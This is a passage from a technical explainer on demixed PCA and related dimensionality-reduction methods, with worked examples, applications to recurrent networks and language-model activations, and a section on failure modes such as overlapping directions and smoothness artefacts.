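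Both methods have short formulas for their decoders. With C as the covariance matrix of the full activity and C_φ as that of the chosen part,

LDA: D contains the eigenvectors of C⁻¹C_φ

dPCA: D contains the eigenvectors of C⁻¹C_φ²

Kobak and colleagues credit the dPCA formula to Maneesh Sahani. It follows from the regression solution without a ridge penalty. The chosen part is uncorrelated with the rest of the activity, so the least-squares matrix is A = C_φC⁻¹. The prediction AX has the covariance C_φC⁻¹C_φ, and each encoder u is an eigenvector of this matrix, with some eigenvalue κ. The decoder is d = Aᵀu = C⁻¹C_φu. Multiplying it by the matrix in the formula gives

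C⁻¹C_φ²d = C⁻¹C_φ(C_φC⁻¹C_φu) = κC⁻¹C_φu = κd

so d is an eigenvector, as claimed.

For a factor with two levels, the extra C_φ usually makes no difference. If the factor is +1 or −1 equally often and moves the population along a single direction a, then C_φ = aaᵀ. Squaring this matrix only multiplies it by the squared length of a, so both formulas have the same leading eigenvector, C⁻¹a. For the units s + c and c, this is (1, −1). The methods can still give different results for a two-level factor if the direction of its effect changes during the trial, because C_φ then combines several directions.

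With three levels, they can disagree even at a single moment. Suppose a stimulus has three equally common levels, and two units respond as follows, measured from their means:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Level 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Level 3 | 4 | 0 |

Level 3 is about three times as far from either level 1 or level 2 as they are from each other. The stimulus variance is 8 in unit 1 and ⅔ in unit 2, with no covariance. Adding independent noise with a variance of 8 to unit 1 and ⅓ to unit 2 brings the total variances to 16 and 1. All the matrices are diagonal, so the eigenvectors lie along the two units' axes and the eigenvalues are simple ratios.

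| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, C⁻¹C_φ | 8/16 = 0.50 | ⅔/1 = 0.67 | Unit 2 |
| dPCA, C⁻¹C_φ² | 64/16 = 4.00 | (4/9)/1 = 0.44 | Unit 1 |

LDA's first component spaces the three levels equally, with level 3 in the middle, so the real arrangement is lost. The component is still better for classification. If the noise is normally distributed, assigning each trial to the nearest average identifies the stimulus 74% of the time from unit 2 alone, but only 57% of the time from unit 1 alone, because levels 1 and 2 coincide in unit 1. However, unit 1 can reconstruct 46% of the stimulus part's variance, and unit 2 only 5%.

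In this example, the methods find the same two axes and differ only in how they rank them, so the difference disappears if the researcher keeps both components. When noise is correlated between units, the axes generally differ too.

On the four real datasets, factorial LDA and dPCA gave very similar components. Kobak and colleagues suggest that this was because the levels were fairly evenly spaced and every decision had only two options. The argument for dPCA over LDA therefore depends on what each method is designed to do, rather than on the results from these recordings.

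Multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) uses a similar matrix, C_noise⁻¹C_φ, to test whether a factor has any effect beyond the noise. The eigenvectors of this matrix make poor demixing axes because it leaves out the other factors. For example, if two units with equal, independent noise respond as s + c and c, the stimulus axis would be (1, 0), which reads out s + c.

### Targeted dimensionality reduction

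Mante and colleagues introduced targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) in 2013. It is the regression method from the earlier comparison on the vibration recordings. In Kobak and colleagues' implementation, it works like this:

1. Run PCA on the condition averages and keep the leading axes, here 20, to filter out noise.
2. For each unit and time point, fit the regression x = β₀ + β_s s + β_d d + β_sd sd + noise.
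3. Collect the values of β_s from all the units into one vector, and project it onto the axes from step 1. Do the same for the other coefficients.
4. For each factor, keep only the vector from the time point at which it is longest.
5. Make these vectors perpendicular, one after another, and use them as readouts.

For the units 2s + d and s + 2d, the regression gives (2, 1) for the stimulus and (1, 2) for the decision, which are dPCA's encoder directions. Step 5 then demixes only the factor that comes last. If the stimulus comes first, its axis stays as it is and reads out 5s + 4d. The decision axis has to be perpendicular to it, so it becomes (−1, 2) and reads out 3d. If the decision comes first, the stimulus axis is demixed and the decision axis stays mixed.

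Kobak and colleagues ran into this problem in their recordings and chose whichever order worked best for each dataset. Even with the best order, TDR's components captured less variance than dPCA's and tended to be more mixed.

TDR also assumes that a unit's response changes linearly with the stimulus value. If a unit's activity is 1, −2 and 1 for a low, medium and high stimulus, the best straight line is flat and β_s is zero. dPCA would find this response because it estimates a separate average for each level. However, dPCA needs enough trials in every condition, while TDR's regression can use continuous values and doesn't need every combination of factors.

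One reviewer said an early draft's comparison with TDR was "a little bit uncharitable" to Mante and colleagues, who were not interested in time-related activity and so had no reason to build components for it. Their regression already contained the necessary term, β₀. Kobak and colleagues accepted the point and added condition-independent TDR components to their comparison. They also acknowledged that TDR could include squared terms, which would pick up the U-shaped response above, or use several time points, which would give more than one axis per factor. They still objected that nobody had proposed a principled way to choose among such extensions.

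Model-based TDR is a later development of the same idea. It still uses regression to find signals that vary with the task. Bayones and colleagues group it with methods that recover differences between trials, which averaging removes. dPCA treats those differences as noise, even if they relate to the animal's behaviour.

### Sparse component analysis

Every method so far except plain PCA needs labels. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, separate signals by when they are active instead. *Neuron* published their method, sparse component analysis (SCA), in 2026, and Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, walks through the mathematics. In the notation used for dPCA, and leaving out constant offsets, SCA minimizes

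‖(X − FDX)W‖² + λ₁‖DX‖₁ + λ₂‖FᵀF − I‖²

The first term is the error in reconstructing the full activity, as in PCA. The weights in W keep periods of high firing from dominating this error. The second term adds up the absolute values of all the components at all times, so it favours components that are often near zero. The third term encourages the unit-length encoders to be perpendicular but doesn't force them to be.

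Suppose two signals are each 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and are never active together. Whenever one is active, their absolute values add up to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two mixed components, each with an absolute value of 0.71 at those moments, so the sum rises to 1.41. Both pairs reconstruct the data equally well, but the second term favours the unmixed pair.

This stops working if the signals overlap too much. If each signal is active for 100 milliseconds and they overlap for τ milliseconds, the unmixed pair has a total of 200 regardless of τ. After the rotation, the sum is 1.41 whenever either signal is active, including when both are, so the total is 1.41 × (200 − τ). This falls below 200 once τ is more than about 58, and SCA then separates the activity into one component for what the signals share and another for how they differ. Zimnik and colleagues consider this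 limit acceptable, since signals that are almost always active together may belong to the same process.

However, it is a serious limit for separating the factors of an experiment. In the example with units 2s + d and s + 2d, the stimulus and the decision are both present in every condition. With unit-length encoders, the absolute values of the two demixed components add up to 4.47 in every condition. The same sum averages only 2.83 for the two principal components, which mix the factors completely. Both pairs reconstruct the activity exactly, but the principal components have the smaller sum and perpendicular axes, so SCA would choose them.

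SCA is more useful for questions that the labels don't cover. In the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets, it found separate sets of components for preparing a reach, carrying it out and holding the arm in place, without information about when each happened. dPCA would be poorly suited to this if the only label were the target, because preparation and movement both depend on the target. Their activity would go into one part, and nothing in the method would keep the two stages in different components. In 2016, Kobak and colleagues had themselves suggested replacing the perpendicular axes within a part with components limited to short periods.

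Another study of the motor cortex, *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, used SCA to complement an analysis that relied on prior assumptions. The researchers had compared the directions that population activity occupied during slow ramps and sine waves of different speeds. That comparison required an informed guess about which skills were in use when, and it didn't show how the underlying signals developed. They used SCA to see the signals directly, without having to guess.

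### Which method to use

The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know and which labels are available.

| Aim | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a recording into as few components as possible | PCA | The components may mix all the factors |
| Separate several labelled factors and still describe the whole recording | dPCA | Every combination of levels needs data, and about 100 units or more |
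| Identify the level of a factor as accurately as possible | LDA or another classifier | Distances between levels may be distorted |
| Find one axis for each of a few continuous variables, or work with missing combinations | TDR | Curved effects, and the order of the axes |
| Study differences between trials of the same condition | Model-based TDR or another single-trial method | The results depend on the model's assumptions |
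| Find stages of activity that nobody has labelled | SCA | Signals that overlap for most of their duration |

None of the first four methods in the table describes how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next. After any smoothing, shuffling the time points in the same way for every unit and condition would not change the axes they find. Studying that process requires a dynamical model, such as jPCA, which looks for rotating patterns of activity.

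## How is it used on artificial neural networks?

dPCA works on any table with one row per unit, so the rows can just as well be the coordinates of an artificial network's activation vector. Such networks remove several obstacles that brain recordings present. The researcher can record every unit at once, which makes pseudo-trials unnecessary, and can feed in any combination of levels, so no condition has to stay empty.

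| In a brain recording | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Coordinate of the activation vector |
| Time within the trial | Token position, layer, or neither |
| Repeated trials | Differently worded sentences |
| Trial-to-trial noise | Differences between those sentences |

A trained language model normally produces the same activity every time it reads the same text, so repeating a sentence adds no variation. To get variation within a condition, researchers have to collect many sentences that share the labelled factors but differ in everything else. dPCA then treats these other differences as noise. The noise therefore depends on the choice of sentences, and a decoder fitted to news headlines may not work on poetry.

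Token position resembles time, but the tenth token may be a verb in one sentence and a full stop in another, so positions don't line up across sentences. The simplest solution is to leave time out, either by recording only the last token or by averaging over the whole sentence. Layers are easier to line up. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. This has the same coordinates throughout, so the researcher can apply one decoder to every layer. The values often grow with depth, and the last layers will then dominate the fit unless the researcher rescales them.

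### A crossed design

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to separate topic from language in a model's activity. The researcher chooses four topics (cooking, football, law and astronomy) and three languages (English, German and Spanish), which make 12 conditions, and collects 50 sentences for each condition. The researcher then runs all 600 sentences through the model and records the 4,096 coordinates of one layer at the last token of each sentence.

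Each unit now has 12 averages. Marginalization divides them into a topic part with 3 degrees of freedom, a language part with 2 and an interaction part with 6. With time left out, these are also the maximum numbers of topic, language and interaction components, however many units the model has.

An interaction may come from the model or from the sentences. If the English football sentences describe the American game and the German ones describe soccer, the difference will appear as an interaction, even if the model represents topic and language separately.

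A good topic decoder should give similar values for legal sentences in all three languages. A stricter test is to fit the decoder on English and German only, then check whether it correctly classifies Spanish sentences by topic.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a design of this kind, with mathematical problems translated into eleven languages. One of its methods takes the activity for each version of a problem, subtracts the average over all its translations, normalizes the result and finds its main directions. This subtraction is close to marginalization, but it leaves the language part and the interaction together. A second method starts from the average activity for each language, which also removes the interaction and leaves at most ten dimensions.

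Neither method is dPCA, because neither fits a separate decoder to cancel the effect of the math problem. *Beyond Accuracy* avoids calling the result pure language, since translation also changes the wording, how the text is split into tokens, and possibly how the model represents the mathematics. The same caution applies to the language part in the illustration.

### More units than sentences

A straight line can divide three points on paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. The same is true of 600 points in a space with 4,096 axes. Some set of weights will almost certainly reproduce the topic labels of all 600 sentences exactly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random.

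Having only 12 averages makes this problem worse. If the researcher fits dPCA to the averages alone, with no penalty and no noise term, it can nearly always find a topic decoder that removes all variation due to language from them. The demixing index on those averages is then 1, whatever the model does. The vibration recordings were much safer because they had 6,012 averages (12 conditions at 501 time points) for 832 neurons.

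The formulas fail too. The matrix XXᵀ has 4,096 rows, but 600 sentences measured from their mean give it a rank of at most 599, so it has no inverse without the ridge penalty. Kobak and colleagues found that the penalty barely helped with their recordings, but here the fit depends on it. The penalized solution can also be written as

A = X_φ (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

which gives the same matrix but inverts a table of 600 by 600 numbers instead of 4,096 by 4,096.

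Cross-validation can choose the penalty only if the test sentences are new. Tokens from one sentence share most of their context, so the researcher must hold out whole sentences rather than random tokens. If the design uses translations, all versions of a sentence must go into the test set together. Otherwise the decoder may classify the Spanish version correctly because it was trained on the English one, without having learned anything general about the topic.

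Templates cause the same problem. Suppose every condition has its own five templates, such as "The judge ruled that ...", with ten ways to complete each one, and that the template and the completion each contribute a variance of 1 to a unit's activity. If the 50 sentences were independent, their average would have a noise variance of 2/50 = 0.04. The actual value is 1/5 + 1/50 = 0.22, about the same as for nine independent sentences. A random test sentence will also share its template with several training sentences, so a decoder that has only learned the word "judge" can score well unless whole templates are held out for testing.

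### Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Most applications of dPCA to artificial networks come from neuroscientists who train a network on an animal's task and analyse the network's activity and the animal's in the same way. Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, using a task in which monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and then reached for the target of that colour. The red target was on the left in some trials and on the right in others, so the colour alone didn't determine the direction of the reach.

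The researchers recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which is closer to the motor output. They also trained a recurrent network with three areas connected in sequence, but did not train it to imitate the recordings. The table gives the share of variance in the condition-independent part, then the share captured by the leading component for each factor.

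| | Condition-independent | Direction | Target positions | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 82% | 7.1% | 0.9% or 1.5% | 1.5% or 0.9% |
| Premotor cortex | 86% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Network, area 1 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Network, area 3 | 49.4% | 48.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(Two passages of the paper give the prefrontal figures for colour and target positions in opposite orders.)

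In both the brain and the network, the later area keeps the direction and loses nearly everything else. A small share of variance doesn't prove a signal is absent, so Kleinman and colleagues also trained classifiers. These identified the colour with 93.4% accuracy from area 1, but only 51.1% from area 3, which is close to guessing. The condition-independent share of variance is much smaller in the network than in the brain. The researchers suggest this is because their network has no strong response to the appearance of an image and doesn't control an arm.

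Any two of the three factors determine the third, so each is the interaction of the other two, like reward in the rat experiments.

Because an artificial network's connection weights are known, researchers can also compare them with the dPCA axes, which is rarely possible in a brain. Kleinman and colleagues compared the axes in area 1 with the connections from area 1 to area 2. The direction axis lined up with the pattern of activity that those connections transmit most strongly, while the colour axis lined up with it no better than a random axis would. The connections therefore transmit direction more strongly than colour, but they don't seem to block colour specifically. The connections within area 1 amplify the colour signal.

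### A memory that reverses

Wan, Menendez and Postle (2022), in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, trained ten networks with 7 units and ten with 60. All were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a recurrent type with gates that control what the network stores. In the task, one of six stimuli appears at each step, and the network has to report whether it matches the one from two steps before. A new stimulus is irrelevant to the next comparison but needed for the one after that, so the network must store it without letting it interfere.

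Wan and colleagues found two components for the stimulus while it was held in memory for later use and two for the period just before its own comparison. Each pair captured between 97.4% and 99.8% of the stimulus variance. In an example network with 7 units, the six stimuli lie in order along the first component while they are held for later, and in the opposite order when the network is about to use them. A component's sign is arbitrary, but the reversal is real because the same decoder gives both orders. They suggest that a change like this keeps a stimulus held for later from influencing the wrong comparison.

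Ordinary PCA had already shown the activity rotating, and the researchers used dPCA to isolate the stimulus. For the networks, however, they fitted the stimulus components at a single time step, using one average for each of the six stimuli. This leaves no other factor to separate, so the input and the target in their formula are identical, and dPCA reduces to ordinary PCA of the averages. The labels helped by determining what to average, but the reversal doesn't depend on demixing.

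They also analysed scalp electrical recordings from 42 people doing a similar task, this time fitting across many time points. The analysis again gave evidence that the stimulus code changes with priority, though not in quite the same way as in the networks.

### Agents that learn from reward

In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained artificial agents to find a reward in a simulated T-shaped maze. Under one rule the reward was always to the agent's right, and under the other it was always in the same place, so the correct turn depended on where the agent started. The agents could see only the squares near them. Some had a recurrent layer, which could retain information about earlier cues, and others had only feedforward layers, whose activity depends on the current view.

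The researchers applied dPCA with components for strategy, time and decision, and compared the results with recordings from the rat hippocampus. The strategy components separated the two rules in the recurrent agent but not in the feedforward one. This fits the idea that the task requires memory, but the two agents also differed in how well they had learned. The feedforward agent performed near chance under the fixed-place rule because it had learned to turn right every time, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting point. This failure may partly explain why its strategy components didn't separate the rules. When both agents could see the entire maze, they performed equally well.

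### Embeddings of stories

Few studies apply dPCA itself to language models. The transformer study that used a two-way ANOVA on task and token, for example, performed the marginalization step but didn't fit dPCA's decoders. But *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* applies the full method to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to summarise a piece of text.

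The researchers asked 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella and to describe a typical daily routine. Participants typed their answers on a screen that showed only the current word, to make typing more like speech. The researchers split each narrative into short utterances, embedded each one, and averaged the embeddings within ten equal stretches of the narrative. They then averaged over participants, who served as the repeated trials. This left 20 averages, ten per narrative, each with 1,536 coordinates, so the warning about having too few averages applies here too. They chose the penalty using the dPCA software's cross-validation.

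dPCA then separated the temporal part, which the two stories share, from the condition part, which distinguishes them. To test the components on new material, the researchers took 10,000 short stories that other language models had written, cut each into six segments, and tried to tell the first three from the last three. The first temporal component managed this with 62.9% accuracy (p = 0.008, compared with axes whose weights the researchers had shuffled). The first condition component reached 53.8%, which was no better than the shuffled axes (p = 0.44).

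The temporal component therefore generalizes beyond the two original stories, though 62.9% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%. The component could be following the time of day rather than an abstract sense of beginning and end, because Cinderella moves from housework to a ball that ends at midnight, and the daily routine moves from morning to bed. Fitting dPCA to more stories, including some that start at night, would help to separate these explanations.

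The researchers also measured how much of each person's narratives the temporal component could reconstruct. The share was lower for people who described their own communication as more eccentric, but the condition component showed no such relationship. Because an embedding represents a finished piece of text, the study provides little evidence about how a model's layers separate factors while it reads or writes.

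### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) analysed the internal activity of three language models using averages and ordinary PCA instead of dPCA. They asked the models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. They averaged a middle layer's activity over the tokens of each response, then over each role's responses. Finally, they subtracted the mean across roles and ran PCA on the result.

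Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component has roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default assistant character is close to the reviewer and consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default activity and the average activity across roles, and it points in a similar direction to the first component.

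Averaging each role's activity over the same questions isolates the part that depends on the role, so this is PCA on one marginalization. That is reasonable for mapping the roles. But Lu and colleagues also use the axis to track how far a model drifts from its default character during a conversation, which means reading it out from activity that still contains everything else. On ordinary chat responses, the role components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance, and they think much of the rest reflects content and syntax.

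They found that models drift most when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask the model to reflect on itself. The model's behaviour changes too, so the subject of the conversation is unlikely to explain the whole shift along the axis, but it could explain part of it. A demixed role decoder would reduce that part, because dPCA would choose the decoder's weights to limit the effect of the question. The interaction would also show whether some kinds of question bring out differences between roles more than others.

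The researchers kept only responses that a second model judged to be in character, and accepted roles with as few as ten such responses, so the responses for two roles may come from different questions. Like unequal trial counts, this can make a role appear to affect a unit that responds only to the questions. Rebalancing would correct this as long as every condition still had responses, but with 240 separate questions, many conditions might have none. Grouping the questions into eight subjects of equal size would give 2,200 conditions, with up to 150 responses each.

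### Varying one factor at a time

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used artificial text whose factors they knew exactly. Five hidden processes each produced a symbol at every step, and each combination of five symbols was one of 432 tokens. A small transformer learned to predict the next token without any indication that each token combined five symbols.

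To predict well, the transformer has to track the state of each of the five processes. Representing the states separately takes two dimensions each, or 10 in total, while representing every joint possibility takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After the transformer was trained on independent processes, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with 135 for the joint representation. The researchers located each factor's subspace by varying that factor while holding the others fixed, and the subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

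Marginalization gives another way to describe the two possibilities. Of the 242 dimensions, 10 are for the separate factors and 232 are for interactions: 40 for pairs, 80 for sets of three, 80 for sets of four and 32 for all five together. The separate representation has no interactions.

Varying one factor doesn't separate that factor's own effect from its interactions with other factors. For the unit in the first marginalization example, changing the stimulus changes the rate by 6 with decision 1 but by only 2 with decision 2, while marginalization gives the average, 4. Without interactions, the two approaches find the same directions. If the subspaces are also perpendicular, demixing adds little.

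dPCA would be more useful in another experiment, where Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another so that tracking them separately lost information. The transformer still learned the separate representation first, then gradually used more dimensions. dPCA could treat the latest symbol from each process as a factor and the earlier symbols as noise, making each of the 432 tokens one condition. Repeating the fit during training would show how much of the activity in the added dimensions comes from interactions between the latest symbols, and which processes those interactions involve.

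## When does it fail or mislead?

dPCA separates factors most easily when their subspaces are perpendicular, as in Shai and colleagues' transformer. The closer the directions of two factors are, the harder they are to demix, and demixing is impossible if the directions coincide. This can happen even with hundreds of units and plenty of trials in every condition.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a stimulus s and a context c, each +1 or −1 in balanced combinations, move the population along the directions a and b. Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. Each unit also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, so the covariance matrix is

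C = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + 0.1I

For a two-level factor with a single direction, the decoder d is proportional to C⁻¹a, which means that Cd has to point along a. Trying d = a − kb gives

Cd = (1.1 − k cos θ)a + (cos θ − 1.1k)b

The second term vanishes if k = cos θ/1.1. The stimulus decoder is therefore proportional to a − b cos θ/1.1, and it reads out

(1 − cos²θ/1.1)s + (cos θ/11)c + noise

| Angle | Weight of stimulus | Weight of context | Demixing index |
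|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10° | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0° | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The index stays high until the angle is quite narrow. Mouille and colleagues found an average angle of 74 degrees between their main position and task axes in single sessions, and at that angle the index would be above 0.999.

When θ is 10 degrees, the weights a − b cos θ would still remove the context completely, but the remaining stimulus signal would have less than a third of the variance of the noise, so dPCA leaves some of the context in.

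The index depends on the noise as much as on the angle. With a noise variance of 1, the index at 30 degrees would be only 0.68. Adding units can help if the new ones respond like the old ones. Doubling the number of units then has the same effect as halving the noise variance, and raises the index at 10 degrees from 0.64 to 0.73.

At 0 degrees, adding units makes no difference. The activity is (s + c)a, so a high stimulus with a low context produces the same activity as a low stimulus with a high context. If the context had twice the effect, the activity would be (s + 2c)a, and the four conditions would be at four different points. A lookup table could then identify the stimulus, but every linear decoder would still return a multiple of s + 2c. A failure to demix therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. Testing a nonlinear classifier on held-out trials can show whether it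 is there.

The encoders reveal this kind of overlap. In the example, they stay at a and b regardless of the noise, so the angle between them is θ even when the decoders can't separate the factors.

When a factor affects activity along several directions, dPCA can rank a direction that only this factor affects above one where its effect is larger but mixed with other factors. Suppose a stimulus has four levels, whose effects on two units are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and a context adds 4 or −4 to unit 1. Without noise, unit 1 has a stimulus variance of 4 and a total variance of 20. Unit 2 has a stimulus variance of 1 and no other variance. dPCA's regression can recover a stimulus variance of 4²/20 = 0.8 from unit 1 and 1 from unit 2, so the first stimulus component comes from unit 2. This component is perfectly demixed, but it misses the 80% of the stimulus variance that is in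 unit 1.

For this reason, *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* runs ordinary PCA on each part separately and then measures how much the resulting subspaces overlap. Two of the subspaces overlapped moderately, more than expected by chance. dPCA gave more distinct axes on the same data, but it needed more components to explain the same variance within a part. Running both analyses shows whether dPCA's clean components come from separate directions in the activity or from leaving out shared ones.

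### Labels that carry more than one meaning

dPCA can also separate the labels perfectly and still leave the researcher with the wrong name for a component. In the visuospatial task, the labels were the position of the first square and the decision, match or non-match. Let p be +1 or −1 for two opposite positions of the first square, and let d be +1 for a match and −1 for a non-match. The second square is then at position pd.

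A unit that responds only to the second square might fire at 10 + 3pd spikes per second, where p is the first square's position and d is the decision. Its rate averages 10 for either first position and for either decision, so dPCA assigns all of its variation to the interaction between the two, although the unit isn't combining them. Kobak and colleagues call such components "stimulus components in disguise".

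Relabelling the conditions by the position of the second square, q = pd, would turn this response into a stimulus part. But the first position is then p = qd, so any memory of the first square would become the interaction. Both labellings are valid. A useful check is to plot each interaction component against every variable that the conditions determine. Kobak and colleagues coloured their curves by the most recent square, which makes it visible that the interaction is a response to the second square. In the odour tasks, the same check shows that the stimulus-decision interaction is reward.

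Relabelling can't help if two variables never vary separately. The rats' choice of port, movement and position always vary together, so only a different experiment could show which of them the "decision" components reflect. Kleinman and colleagues' checkerboard task, for example, separates colour from direction by swapping the sides of the two targets between trials.

The vibration task has a less obvious problem of this kind. When the analysis includes only correct trials, one button always goes with a second vibration that is faster than the first, and the other button with a slower one, so a neuron that fired more for faster vibrations would contribute to the decision part. Error trials, where the button doesn't match the comparison, would help separate the two, but the monkeys made few errors.

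### One signal, several components

In the vibration recordings, the second and third decision components look like the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. Kobak and colleagues think these two components are probably artefacts of small timing differences between neurons.

Suppose two units carry the same signal z(t), which rises and falls once, but unit 1 is early by a short time τ and unit 2 is late by τ. This one signal produces two components. The first is the sum of the two units, which is close to 2z(t). The second is unit 1 minus unit 2, which is close to 2τz′(t), where z′ is the rate of change of z. This difference is positive while the signal rises, zero at the peak and negative while the signal falls.

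For a whole population, let aᵢ be the strength of the signal in unit i and τᵢ the unit's time shift. If the shifts are small, a Taylor expansion gives

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

Collecting the products aᵢτᵢ in a vector w, the population activity is approximately az(t) + wz′(t). For a signal that ends at the level where it began, z and z′ are uncorrelated over time, and the covariance matrix becomes

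C ≈ aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + wwᵀ⟨z′²⟩

The shifts have added a second direction. Later terms of the expansion add further directions with higher derivatives.

The extra variance can be large enough to notice. For a bell-shaped signal with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and shifts with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the second component has about 30²/(2 × 100²) = 4.5% of the variance of the first. The second component will also pass the significance test if the shifts are consistent, because the shifted responses carry information about the decision.

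In recordings pooled from many sessions, the time shifts between neurons may come from day-to-day differences in the animal's timing. In simultaneous recordings, they may reflect a real order in which the neurons fire. In either case, a derivative-shaped component isn't good evidence of a second decision signal. A researcher can compare it with the derivative of the first component, align the trials more closely on the relevant event, or run dPCA on a simulation with one signal and realistic delays.

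Smoothness alone can produce similar shapes. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that PCA finds oscillating components in smooth signals that contain no oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the usual signature, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower ones explain more variance.

An extreme case is a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the components of a long, high-dimensional walk. The kth component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

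A process with no structure beyond its smoothness can look orderly and low-dimensional. In a high-dimensional random walk, the first two principal components vary over time roughly as cos u and cos 2u. Because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The variances of the components fall roughly in the ratios 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first holds about 60% of the total.

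The condition-independent part of dPCA is especially vulnerable to this problem because it contains only changes over time. The same is true of a language-model analysis that treats layers as time, because even random additions to the residual stream would produce cosine-shaped components.

Shuffling trials among conditions, as in the significance test, checks whether a component carries the factor, but not whether the component's shape over time means anything. Testing the shape requires comparison data that are as smooth as the real data. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that shuffling time points destroys the smoothness, while shuffling conditions changes the dimensionality. The study therefore used artificial control data that kept both the smoothness and the dimensionality. It needed these controls to test whether a representation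 was stable, because smooth activity can't change quickly and will look stable for a while regardless of what it represents.

Some patterns don't fit the signature of smoothness, in which the first components change most slowly. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examines a network trained on nuclear physics and finds that the first two principal components of its representations of proton number separate even numbers from odd ones, a pattern that reverses with each added proton.

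### Later components of the same factor

Even without timing errors, the perpendicular encoders within a factor can misrepresent that factor's signals. For example, a two-level stimulus might move the population's activity along one direction while the stimulus is present and along another, 60 degrees away, while the animal remembers it. In this example, the two responses are equally strong and last equally long, and nothing else affects the activity.

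The first stimulus encoder lies halfway between the two directions, and the second is perpendicular to it. For the high stimulus, the components take these values:

| | Stimulus present | Stimulus remembered | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 75% |
| Component 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

The plots would suggest one constant signal and another that reverses, but the activity actually consists of a sensory response followed by a memory response. Both descriptions reconstruct the activity exactly, and dPCA cannot determine that the second is correct.

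Interpreting the plane that the two components span is safer than interpreting either axis alone. The researcher can plot the components against each other, fit the two periods separately, or try sparse component analysis.

Another check is whether a different method finds the same subspace. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compared dPCA with a statistical model of the neurons' responses in eight populations. dPCA's first two or three stimulus components explained most of the stimulus-related variance in all eight, and the activity showed similar patterns in the model's subspaces. PCA on models fitted to each neuron separately also gave similar subspaces. This agreement is evidence for the subspace, but it doesn't determine which axes within it are meaningful.

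### Curved codes and equal averages

The number of components can also exceed the number of variables. If a stimulus can appear at eight positions around a circle, one unit might respond with the cosine of its angle and another with the sine. Position is a single variable, but the eight averages form a ring, and dPCA needs two components to reconstruct it. The two components have equal variance, so any two perpendicular axes in the plane reconstruct the ring equally well, and noise determines which pair the fit returns.

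Dyer and Kording illustrate the same limitation with a dinosaur drawn with one continuous line. PCA describes the drawing with two dimensions, and would give the same components for a simple cloud of points with the same covariance. A nonlinear method such as Isomap, which measures distances along the data, could recover the single line.

dPCA has a further blind spot because its targets are averages. Say a unit fires at either 5 or 15 spikes per second, with equal probability, whenever stimulus A appears, and always at 10 for stimulus B. Both averages are 10, so the stimulus part is zero. The distance of the rate from 10 would identify the stimulus on every trial, but no linear decoder of this unit can separate the two averages. If a nonlinear classifier does much better than the dPCA components on held-out trials, the code may contain something of this kind.

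Bayones and colleagues warn that the maps produced by nonlinear methods can distort the geometry of the data, so these methods need their own checks. They call the linear structure that a projection method returns a subspace, and reserve "manifold" for a possibly curved shape that the activity reproducibly occupies. dPCA can establish only a subspace. Dyer and Kording add that more flexible models can overfit, and cite evidence that jPCA finds rotations that aren't there. In their view, any result of dimensionality reduction is consistent with "a large family of potential realities".

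### Small but reliable signals

dPCA orders its components by explained variance, which depends on the size of a signal in the averaged activity. A small signal can be far more reliable than a large one. Take two units that respond to different factors, each with two levels:

| | Effect | Noise (standard deviation) | Variance of effect | Correct on single trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | ±3 | 10 | 9 | 62% |
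| Unit 2 | ±0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |

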